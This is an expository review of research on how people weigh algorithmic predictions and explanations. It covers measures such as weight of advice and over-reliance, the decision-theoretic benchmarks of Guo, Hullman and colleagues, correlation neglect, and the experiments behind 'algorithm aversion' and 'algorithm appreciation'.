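# How people use algorithmic predictions in their own decisions, with and without explanations

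## The question and how reliance on a prediction is measured

Many institutions now show a person an algorithm's prediction and leave the decision to them. A judge deciding whether to release or detain a defendant before trial sees a risk score, a loan officer sees the chance that an applicant will default, and a doctor sees a likely diagnosis. The prediction is the algorithm's output about one case, whether a probability, a label or a recommended answer. Researchers in several fields study how far people move towards these predictions and whether they follow correct predictions more readily than incorrect ones. Much of this work also tests whether an explanation of the prediction helps. The answers matter for policy because policymakers have often counted on the person to correct the algorithm's failures, as *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) points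 out.

Suppose a person reads a defendant's file and puts the chance that he will break the terms of his release at 30%. An algorithm puts it at 60%. The person thinks again and settles on 45%. The usual measure of such a move is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first judgement to the prediction that the final judgement covers:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (prediction − first) = (45 − 30) / (60 − 30) = 0.5

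A weight of 0 means the person ignored the prediction, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. A weight of 0.5 means they weighted it equally with their own view, which is more weight than people typically give to advice.

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves toward a prediction, but not whether the move made the estimate more accurate. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) asked online workers to estimate risks from real pretrial and loan records. They scored each estimate as 1 − (estimate − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose a person puts the risk that a defendant will break the terms of release at 0.30, sees a prediction of 0.60, and raises the estimate to 0.45. The person's score rises from 0.51 to 0.70 if the defendant breaks the terms, and falls from 0.91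 to 0.80 if he does not. The weight of advice is 0.5 in both cases.

A single outcome cannot show whether moving from 30% to 45% was wise. Over many similar defendants, the move improves the average score if more than 37.5% of them break the terms, because 37.5% is the midpoint between the two estimates and the estimate nearer the true rate scores better on average.

The weight of advice becomes unreliable when the prediction is close to the first judgement. Someone who moves from 58% to 62% after seeing a prediction of 60% gets a weight of 2. Green and Chen therefore excluded cases in which the gap was under five percentage points. The measure also requires a first judgement, but in most of their conditions participants saw the prediction straight away. Green and Chen instead used the average estimate of a separate group that had judged the same case without the algorithm. This works for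 averages but can mislead about individuals. If the group's average is 30% and the prediction is 60%, a person who ignored the algorithm and would have said 45% anyway still gets a weight of 0.5.

### Reliance, trust and calibration

Reliance is a behaviour, measured by how often or how far a person adopts the prediction when it differs from their own judgement. Trust is an attitude, roughly the belief that a system will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, argued that trust guides reliance, especially when people cannot fully understand a system. But trust does not determine reliance. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best option. Another client may trust the adviser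 in general but reject a particular recommendation. Time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect reliance, so a questionnaire about trust cannot replace a record of what people decided.

"Calibration" has two senses in this literature. A model's probabilities are calibrated if, for example, about 60% of the defendants it gives a 60% chance of breaking the terms of their release go on to break them. A person's reliance is calibrated if they rely on the prediction more in cases where it is more accurate. Green and Chen use both senses when they report that their pretrial model was well calibrated and then test whether participants calibrated their reliance on it.

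A well-calibrated model isn't necessarily useful. In Green and Chen's data, 29.8% of released defendants broke the terms of their release. A model that assigned a 30% risk to every one of them would be almost perfectly calibrated but useless for separating risky defendants from safe ones. Even when a model is well calibrated, its users' reliance on it may not be, since they may give its predictions the same weight in every case.

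### Measures for yes/no answers

Many experiments ask for a choice instead of a percentage. For example, a person might judge whether each of 40 hotel reviews is genuine or fake, and then see an algorithm's prediction for each. Suppose the algorithm is right on 30 reviews and wrong on 10. The person's first judgements match 20 of the right predictions and 6 of the wrong ones, and the person keeps those answers. In the remaining 14 cases, the person switches to the algorithm's answer in 5 of the 10 where it is right and 1 of the 4 where it is wrong.

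| Measure | What it counts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Final answers that match the prediction, out of all cases | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| Switching | Changes to the predicted answer, out of all first disagreements | 6 of 14 (43%) |
| Over-reliance | Wrong predictions accepted, out of all wrong predictions | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Under-reliance | Right predictions rejected, out of all right predictions | 5 of 30 (17%) |
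| Error recovery | Right final answers, out of all wrong predictions | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Relative AI reliance | Switches to the prediction, out of cases where the first judgement was wrong and the prediction right | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Relative self-reliance | First judgements kept, out of cases where the first judgement was right and the prediction wrong | 3 of 4 (75%) |

When a question has only two possible answers, anyone who rejects a wrong prediction gives the right answer, so avoiding over-reliance is the same as recovering from the error. With more options, a participant can reject the wrong prediction and still choose another wrong answer, which avoids over-reliance without recovering from the error. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used puzzles and law-school admission questions with several possible answers each, and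 counted a recovery only when the participant rejected the wrong prediction and found the right answer.

Schemmer and colleagues devised the two "relative" measures in the table because the others don't show how the person reached the final answer. Without a recorded first judgement, researchers can't calculate switching or either relative measure. They can still calculate agreement, over-reliance, under-reliance and error recovery, but these are less informative. In the example, the final answer matches the prediction 32 times, but the person already held that answer in 26 of those cases and changed their mind in only 6. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states the general rule that nobody can infer reliance from the result when the first judgement matches the advice. The distinction also matters morally. An algorithm does a particular kind of harm when it leads a doctor to abandon a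 correct diagnosis, which it doesn't do when it merely makes the same mistake as the doctor.

These counts don't show why a person accepted a wrong prediction. One possible cause is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output without checking it enough. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (2024), a paper on hiring, takes its definition of the bias from earlier work by Mosier and colleagues, who distinguished two errors it causes. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour that the software left unmarked. In a commission error, the person acts on a wrong output. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) applies this distinction to clinicians who use AI, and describes a commission error as following wrong advice despite holding clinical information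 that contradicts it. Over-reliance can also occur without automation bias, since a person may check a wrong prediction carefully and still find it convincing. To tell whether automation bias was the cause, an experiment has to record how people checked the prediction as well as what they answered.

### From reliance to better decisions

How often people follow an algorithm's predictions is a poor measure of how accurate their decisions are. Schoeffer and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that is right in 7 of 10 yes/no cases and a person who follows 7 of its 10 predictions. If the person follows the 7 right predictions and overrides the 3 wrong ones, every decision is correct. If the person overrides 3 right predictions instead, accuracy drops to 40%. A person who cannot tell right predictions from wrong ones, and so follows 70% of each, is correct 58% of the time on average (0.7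 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), compared with 70% for following the algorithm every time.

Researchers commonly judge the accuracy of a person using AI by two standards. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) defines augmentation as the person and AI together doing better than the person alone, and synergy as the two together doing better than either alone. Other authors call synergy "complementarity". The person with the 40 hotel reviews starts with 60% correct and finishes with 70%, which is augmentation. There is no synergy, because the algorithm alone scores 75%.

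Real experiments show the same pattern. Vaccaro and colleagues cite one by Cabrera and colleagues in which people alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI again 73%, and the combination 90%, so only the bird task produced synergy. Augmentation is a sensible test when law or ethics requires a person to decide, but a weak one when full automation is an option, because a person can pass it just by copying a better algorithm some of the time.

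### The main experimental designs

The simplest design compares people who see a prediction with people who do not. Green and Chen gave both groups cases from the same pool of 300, so that a difference between the groups' scores reflects the algorithm and not the difficulty of the cases. This design measures the net effect of the prediction on decisions but cannot show who changed their mind.

In a before-and-after design, which psychologists call the judge-advisor design, the person judges a case, sees the prediction and judges the same case again. But asking for a first judgement may change the behaviour being studied. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may anchor on their own first answer, and that many real decision-makers never form an independent judgement before the prediction appears. Stopping to think could also make people more accurate. Steyvers and Kumar (2023), in *Three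 Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, report that some studies found better decisions when people had to answer first, while others found no difference. They also describe variants in which people see the prediction only if they ask for it, or see it after a delay.

To isolate the effect of an explanation, researchers show everyone the prediction and only some people the explanation. If they instead compared people who saw both with people who had no help at all, the measured effect would include the effect of the prediction. Cohen and colleagues measured the two effects separately in the same people. Their 27 participants answered a visual puzzle, saw the predicted answer, and then saw an explanation, and they could revise their answer after seeing each one.

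### Types of explanation

An explanation is anything presented with a prediction to show why the algorithm made it. Local explanations cover a single output, while global ones describe how the model behaves as a whole. Most of the experiments use local explanations, most commonly feature importance, which indicates how strongly each piece of information pushed the prediction up or down. For example, Green and Chen listed the attributes that made the algorithm rate a person's risk as notably higher or lower. For text, the display usually highlights influential words. For images, it is a heatmap over the parts that mattered most. One method finds these parts by covering small areas of the image and recording how the output changes.

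Other explanations show similar cases from the data, or describe what would have had to be different for the prediction to change (a counterfactual). More recent studies use rationales written by an expert or a language model. A rationale can be fluent but wrong, and any type of explanation can be faulty even when the prediction is right.

Many systems also display a probability or a confidence level. This shows how certain the prediction is but gives no reason for it, so it is not strictly an explanation. Experiments often compare it with explanations because it might also help people decide when to override the prediction.

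### Rival definitions

The table above reflects one set of choices, and researchers have not agreed on a standard set. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 papers, selected from 729 search results, that objectively measured whether people relied on AI when they should. Ten of these take what the review calls the traditional view and count any wrong final answer after a wrong prediction as over-reliance. Another ten follow Schemmer and colleagues and exclude every case in which the person's first judgement matched the prediction. The last two take a "dominance" view and sort cases by whether the AI's influence helped or harmed.

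Definitions of reliance differ in how they label the same cases. In the hotel-review example, the person and the algorithm made the same mistake 6 times. All 6 count as over-reliance under the traditional view, while Schemmer and colleagues exclude them. In 5 other cases, the person switched from a wrong answer to a correct prediction, which is appropriate reliance under the traditional view but "beneficial over-reliance" under the dominance view.

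Even researchers who agree on the term "over-reliance" may divide by different totals, so three papers could report 70%, 25% and 7% for the same behaviour. The 70% in the table is out of all 10 wrong predictions. Schemmer and colleagues would count only the 4 of these where the person was right at first. The person switched to the wrong answer in 1 of them, or 25%. The formula in the review's appendix divides that 1 case by all 14 cases in which the person at first disagreed with the prediction, which gives 7%. The appendix also inverts the formula for weight of advice, so the defendant example would come out at 2 instead of 0.5.

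Schoeffer and colleagues define over-reliance across all of a person's decisions instead of case by case. People over-rely if they follow the algorithm more often than it is right. The person in the example followed it 80% of the time and it was right 75% of the time, so they over-relied by this definition, even though they rejected half of the correct predictions that would have fixed a mistake. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) define reliance formally in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, using a benchmark that combines the person's information and the algorithm's in the best possible way.

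Of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured over-reliance and only 8 measured under-reliance, so this research is better able to detect over-reliance. Twenty had participants make a first judgement before seeing the prediction. That share is probably lower in the field as a whole, because the review excluded studies that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching. Nearly all the participants were lay people.

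All these measures depend on a case having a right answer and on the person either accepting or rejecting the prediction. A draft letter or a summary from a language model often has no single right version, and people can keep only part of it. Raees and Papangelis found very little work on how to measure reliance on this kind of output.

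## Theory: what a rational person would gain from a prediction

Counting the wrong predictions people accept and the right ones they reject evaluates decisions by their outcomes. But people deciding whether to follow a prediction don't yet know the outcome, and can only go by how likely each answer is to be right. Researchers using statistical decision theory therefore compare people with an imaginary rational person who knows how often each outcome occurs and how reliably each piece of information points to it. For each case, the rational person updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule and chooses the option with the highest expected score. Nobody decides like this, but the rational person's expected score is the best anyone could expect with the same information.

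*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) uses the example of booking a flight that may be late. Booking scores 0.5 if the flight is on time and −1 if it is late. Not booking scores −0.5 if the flight is on time and 0.8 if it is late. The two options have equal expected scores when the chance of a delay is about 36%, so a rational person books only below that figure. At 40% they don't book, even though the flight will probably be on time. That decision is right even if the flight turns out to be on time and they score −0.5.

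### Reliance loss and discrimination loss

Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman apply this reasoning to reliance in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They assume that a person forms an answer, looks at the AI's answer and then chooses between the two. The reliance level is the probability that the person chooses the AI's answer when the two differ.

Two scores serve as reference points for a person's actual score. The rational baseline is the expected score of the better of two fixed policies, always keeping one's own answer or always taking the AI's. The rational benchmark is the expected score of a rational person who looks at each case and both answers, then picks the answer with the higher expected score. The gap between the two is the most that case-by-case judgement can add.

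When a person and an AI disagree on a yes/no case, one of them must be right. If they disagree on 100 such cases and the AI is right in 60, the person is right in 40.

| How the person chooses | AI answers followed | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Always keeps their own answer | 0 | 40 |
| Follows the AI in 60 cases picked at random | 60 | 52 on average |
| Always follows the AI | 100 | 60 |
| Follows the AI exactly when it is right | 60 | 100 |

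Suppose the AI is right in 60 of 100 cases and the person is right in the other 40. Someone who follows the AI in 60 cases chosen at random gets, on average, 36 of those right, plus 16 of the 40 they answer themselves, for a total of 52. If the case information reveals who is right, a rational person also follows the AI 60 times but gets all 100 right. The random follower therefore relies on the AI as often as they should, but does worse than someone who always follows it and gets 60 right.

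Guo, Wu and their co-authors split the shortfall into two parts. Reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, is the gap between the rational benchmark and the best score possible at the person's reliance level. Discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases, is the gap between that best possible score and the person's actual score. They divide both losses by the gap between the baseline and the benchmark. The random follower has no reliance loss and a discrimination loss of (100 − 52) / (100 − 60) = 1.2, which is more than the whole possible gain over the baseline.

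Case information seldom shows for certain who is right. Suppose instead that the AI has an 80% chance of being right in 50 routine disagreements and a 40% chance in 50 unusual ones. The AI is still right 60 times on average. A rational person follows it only in the routine cases and gets 70 right on average. The random follower still averages 52, but now follows the AI slightly too often, in 60% of the disagreements instead of the rational 50%. The best possible average for someone who follows the AI 60% of the time is 68, so the reliance loss is (70 − 68) / 10 = 0.2 and the discrimination loss is (68 − 52) / 10 = 1.6.

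If nothing distinguishes one disagreement from another, a rational person follows the AI every time, including the 40 times it is wrong. The usual error count would classify all 40 as over-reliance, but the framework defines over-reliance as following the AI more often than a rational person would. By that definition, this person does not over-rely, and someone who follows the AI only 60 times under-relies.

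This difference in definition explains how the same studies could seem to support opposite conclusions. Researchers often found that people with an AI did worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people should have followed it more. The same researchers then counted errors and attributed the poor performance to people accepting wrong predictions, which suggests that they should have followed it less. These findings can both occur when people choose poorly which predictions to follow.

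The two losses call for different remedies. Someone who follows the AI too rarely overall may only need to know how accurate it is, while someone who follows it in the wrong cases needs help recognizing when to follow it, and may be misjudging either the AI's chances of being right or their own. Measuring both losses in points also keeps harmless deviations from counting as large errors, because any level of reliance gives the same score when the person and the AI are equally likely to be right.

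The framework covers only choices between two answers, so it does not fit a person who moves a risk estimate from 30% to 45% after seeing a prediction of 60%. It also needs a record of the person's own answer. The benchmark is hard to calculate when every case is a unique text, because a simulated rational person who has seen the outcomes can memorise them and score perfectly. Guo, Wu and their co-authors therefore checked the results of their reanalysis of three published experiments against a lower estimate, which they obtained by grouping similar cases.

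### Why an explanation adds nothing for a rational person

Suppose the person also sees an explanation of the prediction. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove that a rational person gains nothing from it. The explanation is the result of a calculation with two inputs, the facts of the case and the prediction. A rational person who has both inputs learns nothing new from the result:

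P(outcome | case, prediction, explanation) = P(outcome | case, prediction)

If the probabilities are the same, the rational person makes the same choice and expects the same score. The proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which implies that a signal computed from other information can never be more useful than that information.

For example, a loan officer reads that an applicant has missed three payments and sees a 40% predicted chance of default. A feature-importance display then shows that the missed payments raised the prediction most. A rational officer already knew about the missed payments and how often such applicants default.

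The same argument applies to the prediction itself. If a person can see everything the model used, the prediction is just a calculation on facts they already have. A rational person does not need it, because they are assumed to know everything the model could have learned from its training data. They gain from a prediction only when the model used something they cannot see. An explanation can also help in that case. For example, if a hospital's algorithm uses records that a doctor cannot open, a display that names the decisive record gives the doctor new information.

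Outside that exception, anyone who adds an explanation is relying on people having some limitation that it can help with. Guo and colleagues describe two such limitations. Someone who takes in only part of a long file may find it easier to learn from the highlighted features than from the whole file. Someone who understands the file but chooses badly under time pressure could use the explanation to check the prediction. If the explanation gives most weight to a feature they consider irrelevant, they have a reason to doubt the prediction.

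A person who knows nothing about how the features or the predictions relate to the outcome cannot judge the prediction or the explanation. Only direct information, such as the probability that the prediction is right, would help.

The rational benchmark also limits what explanations can achieve. In an example based on hospital records and chest X-rays, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. Guo and colleagues calculate that perfect use of the patient's information would add about 0.12 to the expected score, roughly a quarter of what a rational person would score without that information. No explanation computed from the same information can raise a doctor's expected score above what perfect use would achieve. If the possible gain had been close to zero, testing explanations on this task would have had little point.

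Explanations may help because people have limited attention. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) models this with an algorithm that picks out a few facts about each case, without making a prediction, for a reader who has no time for the rest. A "naive" reader of a job application takes the highlighted facts at face value and fills in the others with a best guess. A "sophisticated" reader also draws conclusions from what the algorithm left out.

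Guo and Spiess ran a simulation with data on about 1,500 homes in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area. Choosing up to ten features separately for each home cut the error by more than half compared with showing the same features every time. It also beat showing all 43 features, because extra facts can mislead a reader who does not combine them correctly. But a selection designed for sophisticated readers can do arbitrarily badly with naive ones. A designer therefore needs to know how real readers behave, which this simulation cannot show because it used mathematical models of readers.

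### Shared evidence and double-counting

People can also misjudge how the AI's evidence relates to their own. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease, and a blood test comes back positive. This result is four times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it (a likelihood ratio of 4), so the odds rise from 1:1 to 4:1, or a probability of 80%. An algorithm that uses the same test also gives 80%. If the doctor treats its prediction as independent evidence, she multiplies the odds by 4 again and gets 16:1, or 94%. The correct probability is still 80%, because the prediction is based on the test she has already counted.

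Double-counting can reverse a decision. Suppose the doctor's examination also found a sign that is five times as common in patients without the disease. The correct odds of disease are then 4:5, or 44%, and the patient is probably healthy. If she counts the test twice, the odds become 16:5, or 76%.

This error is known as correlation neglect. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, cite evidence for it from laboratory experiments by Enke and Zimmermann and from a study of radiologists by Agarwal and colleagues. They use it to work out when an AI helps and when it harms. Their starting point is an equation that holds for squared error and similar measures of loss:

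improvement from the AI = marginal value of its information − behavioural penalty

The marginal value is what a rational person would gain from the AI on top of what they already know. It is never negative, since a rational person can ignore useless information. The behavioural penalty is what the actual person loses by using the AI's information less well than a rational person would. So in this model, an AI makes decisions worse only when the penalty exceeds the marginal value.

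An AI's accuracy when used alone is a poor guide to how much it adds to a person's own judgment. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of the patients who have it and wrongly flag 1% of those who don't. A flag from either one alone raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, which may be too low to justify treatment. If the two use separate evidence, flags from both raise it to 83.1%, which can be enough to decide. By contrast, an accurate AI that reads the same X-ray as an expert may add almost nothing.

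Two other papers support the emphasis on what the AI adds. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) reports larger improvements over people alone when the AI model had more of the information that people were not using. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) show that when a person is unsure how good the available information is, some strategies still guarantee an improvement if the AI's errors are negatively correlated with the person's.

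Amin and colleagues measure shared evidence by the overlap, which is the fraction of the AI's evidence that the person already has. In their model, the person and the AI each estimate a quantity from a number of equally informative cues. Suppose the person has 100 cues, two-thirds of the AI's cues are among them, and general background knowledge is worth another 100. Their formulas then give these average squared errors, on a scale where background knowledge alone gives 1:

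| AI's cues (of which shared) | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI, ignoring overlap | Rational person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (20) | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 90 (60) | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| 120 (80) | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.44 |

With 30 cues, the AI could reduce the error by 0.009, but double-counting adds 0.020, so the person does better without the AI. Amin and colleagues call this impairment. With 90 cues, there is synergy. With 120 cues, the person still gains from the AI but would do better to let it decide, so this is the automation regime. The rational person has the lowest error in every row.

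The sequence depends on what share of the AI's cues the person already has. If the share is below one half, even a weak AI helps. Above one half, a weak AI does harm and only a stronger one helps. Above a further threshold, three-quarters in this example, synergy is impossible, and either the person or the AI, whichever is more accurate, should decide alone.

Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually becomes the best choice as AI improves. They assume that people will still ignore the overlap however good the AI becomes. They also treat the overlap as fixed, because an AI that draws more cues from the same pool picks up familiar and new ones in roughly constant proportions. New sensors or new kinds of data would change those proportions, and people might learn to allow for shared evidence.

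### Too little trust as well as too much

Correlation neglect is only one way to misuse a prediction, and theory alone cannot show whether people are prone to it. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, extend the model to yes/no decisions and add a second possible error, in which people give the AI's evidence too much or too little weight. They call this weight trust, although it describes behaviour rather than an attitude. A weight of 1 means that the person does not discount the AI's evidence.

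If a person ignores the overlap, a weak AI does harm once the overlap exceeds 1 − weight/2, which is 50% for someone who gives the AI full weight and 75% for someone who gives it half. People who trust the AI too little gain less from a strong one, but their low trust can protect them if they double-count, so raising everyone's trust to the "correct" level would make some people's decisions worse.

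Kong and colleagues then fitted the model to ChatBench, a dataset in which online workers answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two language models. They used 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers. Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4% with the AI. The workers' main error was to give the AI's evidence too little weight, only about a quarter of what a rational person would have given it. The overlap was only about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for the weaker Llama-3.1-8b, so there was little evidence to double-count, and the estimates ruled out complete neglect of the overlap.

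More trust in the AI would have helped some workers but not others. GPT-4o alone scored 88.4%, while the workers who used it scored 85.1%. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that used the worker's stated confidence and the AI's accuracy on each question to choose between their answers. The rule raised the score with GPT-4o to 87.7%, but with Llama-3.1-8b it scored 1.4 percentage points lower than the workers themselves. Kong and colleagues suggest that the workers did better in that case because they could read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning, which the rule could not do.

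Kong and colleagues measured the AI's evidence on each question by its accuracy over as many as 50 attempts, but the workers saw the AI's response without this record. The quarter weight may therefore partly reflect missing information, which the model counts as too little trust.

### What an experiment has to tell its participants

Hullman and colleagues generalize this concern, arguing that researchers can call participants' decisions flawed only if the participants had enough information for a rational person to find the best decision. Participants need to know the options, the possible outcomes and how the researchers will score each combination. They also need the probability of each outcome in the case before them, or enough information to work it out.

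In their flight example, participants learn that a model is right 80% of the time, but not how many flights are late. If 10% are late and the model is equally accurate for late and punctual flights, a predicted delay comes true only 31% of the time. If half of all flights are late, it comes true 80% of the time. When both kinds of mistake are equally bad, participants who see a predicted delay should still book the flight in the first situation but not in the second. A participant who accepts a false prediction of delay may have made a reasonable guess about the share of late flights. A researcher who calls this over-reliance is judging the participant by information the participant didn't have.

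The best decision depends just as much on the scoring. At a 40% chance of delay, a rational person declines the flight under the unequal scores described earlier, but books it if both mistakes carry the same penalty. Participants who don't know the scores have to guess them, and their guesses will differ. Hullman and colleagues recommend asking for probabilities and rewarding them with a "proper" scoring rule, under which nobody can expect to score better by misreporting their beliefs. The squared-error score that Green and Chen used for risk estimates is one such rule.

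Few experiments met this requirement. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions from 2018 to 2021, of which 39 set tasks with a right answer. All 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 7 gave participants enough information in every experimental condition, and another 3 did so in some. In 25 of the 39, the researchers scored the answers by a different rule from the one that set participants' pay.

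When an experiment meets the condition, researchers can ask at which step a participant lost points. The participant may have started from the wrong base rate, misread the display, updated their beliefs incorrectly, or chosen badly given what they believed. To separate these steps, researchers usually need to ask extra questions, such as asking for a probability as well as a decision. A participant who misunderstood the task can appear to have failed at any of these steps.

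Hullman and colleagues argue that withholding the base rate and an explicit score from participants doesn't reproduce the real setting, even though real decision-makers rarely have either. A judge has goals and experience that an online participant lacks, and the participant fills the gap with guesses that the researcher cannot see. Participants could rely on what they already know about flights or defendants, but then the experiment also tests whether their prior beliefs happen to match the researcher's dataset.

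The condition limits what researchers can claim about bias, but not what they can claim about a prediction's effects. If they randomly assign people to see a prediction or not, and those who see it are more accurate, the prediction improved their decisions, whatever they knew about base rates. This result does not show that the people without the prediction reasoned badly.

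## Experiments that record a judgement before and after the prediction

Psychologists first used the before-and-after design to study how people take advice from each other. It goes back to the "judge-advisor system" of Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in which one person, the judge, makes the decision and the others only advise. In the version that became standard, the judge estimates a number, such as the distance between two cities, and the advice is usually another number shown on a screen. Later researchers could therefore study algorithmic advice by changing the label on that number from a person to an algorithm.

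### How much weight people give to advice

In the first meta-analysis of these experiments, researchers pooled 346 effect sizes from 53 articles, with 17,296 participants. The average weight of advice was 0.39, so people typically moved about two-fifths of the way to the adviser's estimate. Psychologists call this tendency to give one's own estimate more weight egocentric discounting. One account is that people know the reasons for their own answer but not for the adviser's. If that is right, showing an explanation with a prediction should increase the prediction's weight, whether or not the prediction is correct.

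The weight people give to advice is usually compared with 0.5, which is the best weight when the judge and the adviser are equally accurate and make independent errors. Suppose each has an average squared error of 100. Ignoring the advice leaves the error at 100, and averaging the two estimates cuts it to 50. A weight of 0.39 gives 0.61² × 100 + 0.39² × 100, or about 52, so typical discounting adds very little error here. It adds far more when the adviser is better than the judge, as algorithms often are. If the adviser's squared error is 25, the best weight is 0.8, which gives an error of 20, while a weight of 0.39 gives 41.

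People give only a little more weight to advice when the adviser is described as better. The average weight was 0.32 for advisers described as low in quality, 0.37 for those described neutrally and 0.48 for those described as high in quality. The researchers could code the actual accuracy of the advice for only 35% of the effect sizes, so it's unclear from the meta-analysis whether people gave more weight to more accurate advice. When the description was neutral, people moved 55% of the way toward the advice on subjective or uncertain questions, such as stock forecasts, and 35% on questions with one correct answer. The researchers detected no effect of participants' age, gender or culture. The true average may be below 0.39, because the researchers found signs that studies with low weights were missing from the published record.

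### Abandoning an algorithm after seeing it err

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) instead tested whether people would let an algorithm replace their own judgement altogether. They ran five studies with 2,367 participants. In three, participants used application data to predict MBA students' percentile rank among their classmates. In the other two, they ranked US states by the number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model built on the same kinds of information also made forecasts.

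In four of the studies, some participants first saw the model's forecasts alongside the true results, some made their own forecasts and learned the results, some did both, and some did neither. They then chose which forecasts would determine their bonus. In the first study, this choice covered ten forecasts, and participants could not mix the two sources or switch between them.

People's average error was 15–29% higher than the model's for the students and 90–97% higher for the airline rankings. But participants who had seen the model perform chose it less often than those who had not. Of the 741 people who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better, and they were still among the least likely to choose it. In the first study, average confidence in the model, on a 1–5 scale, was 3.04 among people with no experience of it and 2.49 among those who had seen only its results. Making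 forecasts and seeing their own larger errors did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves.

People who had seen the model perform were about equally confident in the model and the human, yet most of them bet on the human, so lower confidence in the model doesn't fully explain the choice. The pattern also held when the human was another participant, although people were then more willing to choose the model.

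The evidence is weaker for people who had watched the model win. In the first airline study, they did not differ reliably from people who had never seen it perform (p = 0.11). Dietvorst and colleagues had also found weaker results in similar earlier studies, so they repeated the airline study with 1,036 people and found a clear difference.

"Algorithm Aversion: People Erroneously Avoid Algorithms After Seeing Them Err" used the term "algorithm aversion" for the reluctance to use a superior algorithm. Many later writers took the term to mean that people distrust algorithms in general, but the paper's experiments tested what happens after people have seen an algorithm make mistakes.

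### Giving an algorithm more weight than a person

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, also used the before-and-after design. In most of their experiments, everyone who did a task saw the same advice, and only its stated source differed. In one, participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then saw an estimate of 163 pounds, one pound below the truth. This estimate was the average guess of 415 earlier participants, so the researchers could truthfully attribute it either to people or to an algorithm that had averaged their answers.

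| Task | Participants | Weight, "algorithm" label | Weight, "human" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a man's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Predict songs' positions in a music chart | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict how one person would rate another as a date | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Guess a man's weight, with one other person as the human adviser | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

People consistently gave more weight to advice labelled as coming from an algorithm than to advice labelled as coming from a person, even when predicting romantic attraction. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers with expertise in decision-making to predict the romantic attraction result, and on average they expected people to give more weight to the advice labelled as human.

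People can give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's and still give it too little. In a further experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues explained where the advice came from. The human advice was one randomly chosen person's guess, and the algorithm's advice drew on the guesses of 314 people. By the researchers' standard, participants should have given the human advice a weight of 0.5 and the algorithm's advice a weight of 1. They gave about 0.24 and 0.34, so they fell further short of the standard with the algorithm.

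Expertise reduced the preference. Logg and colleagues asked 301 online workers and 70 US national security professionals to do the photograph task and make three forecasts about business and world events. The professionals largely dismissed the advice under either label. When the advice was labelled as an algorithm's, their forecasts were less accurate than the online workers'. The accuracy comparison covers only three events, and the advice was poor for one of them. It gave a 12% chance that a government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack, and the government did.

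### How both results can be true

The two sets of experiments measured reliance at different stages. Logg and colleagues gave participants no feedback on the algorithm's accuracy. Dietvorst and colleagues compared people who had seen the model's errors with people who had not, and found aversion among those who had. The others either preferred the model or were indifferent. A person can therefore favour an algorithm at first and abandon it after seeing it make mistakes. Real decision-makers may be at either stage, since a weather forecaster learns the result the next day but someone who forecasts a conflict between countries may wait years.

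Whether people choose an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task with 403 people who had seen no forecasts. When the alternative was another participant, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when it was their own estimate. Some of what looks like aversion to algorithms is therefore a preference for one's own opinion. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports a similar result from an online fact-checking experiment, in which participants responded too little to the AI's predictions and overconfidence in their own information was a major reason.

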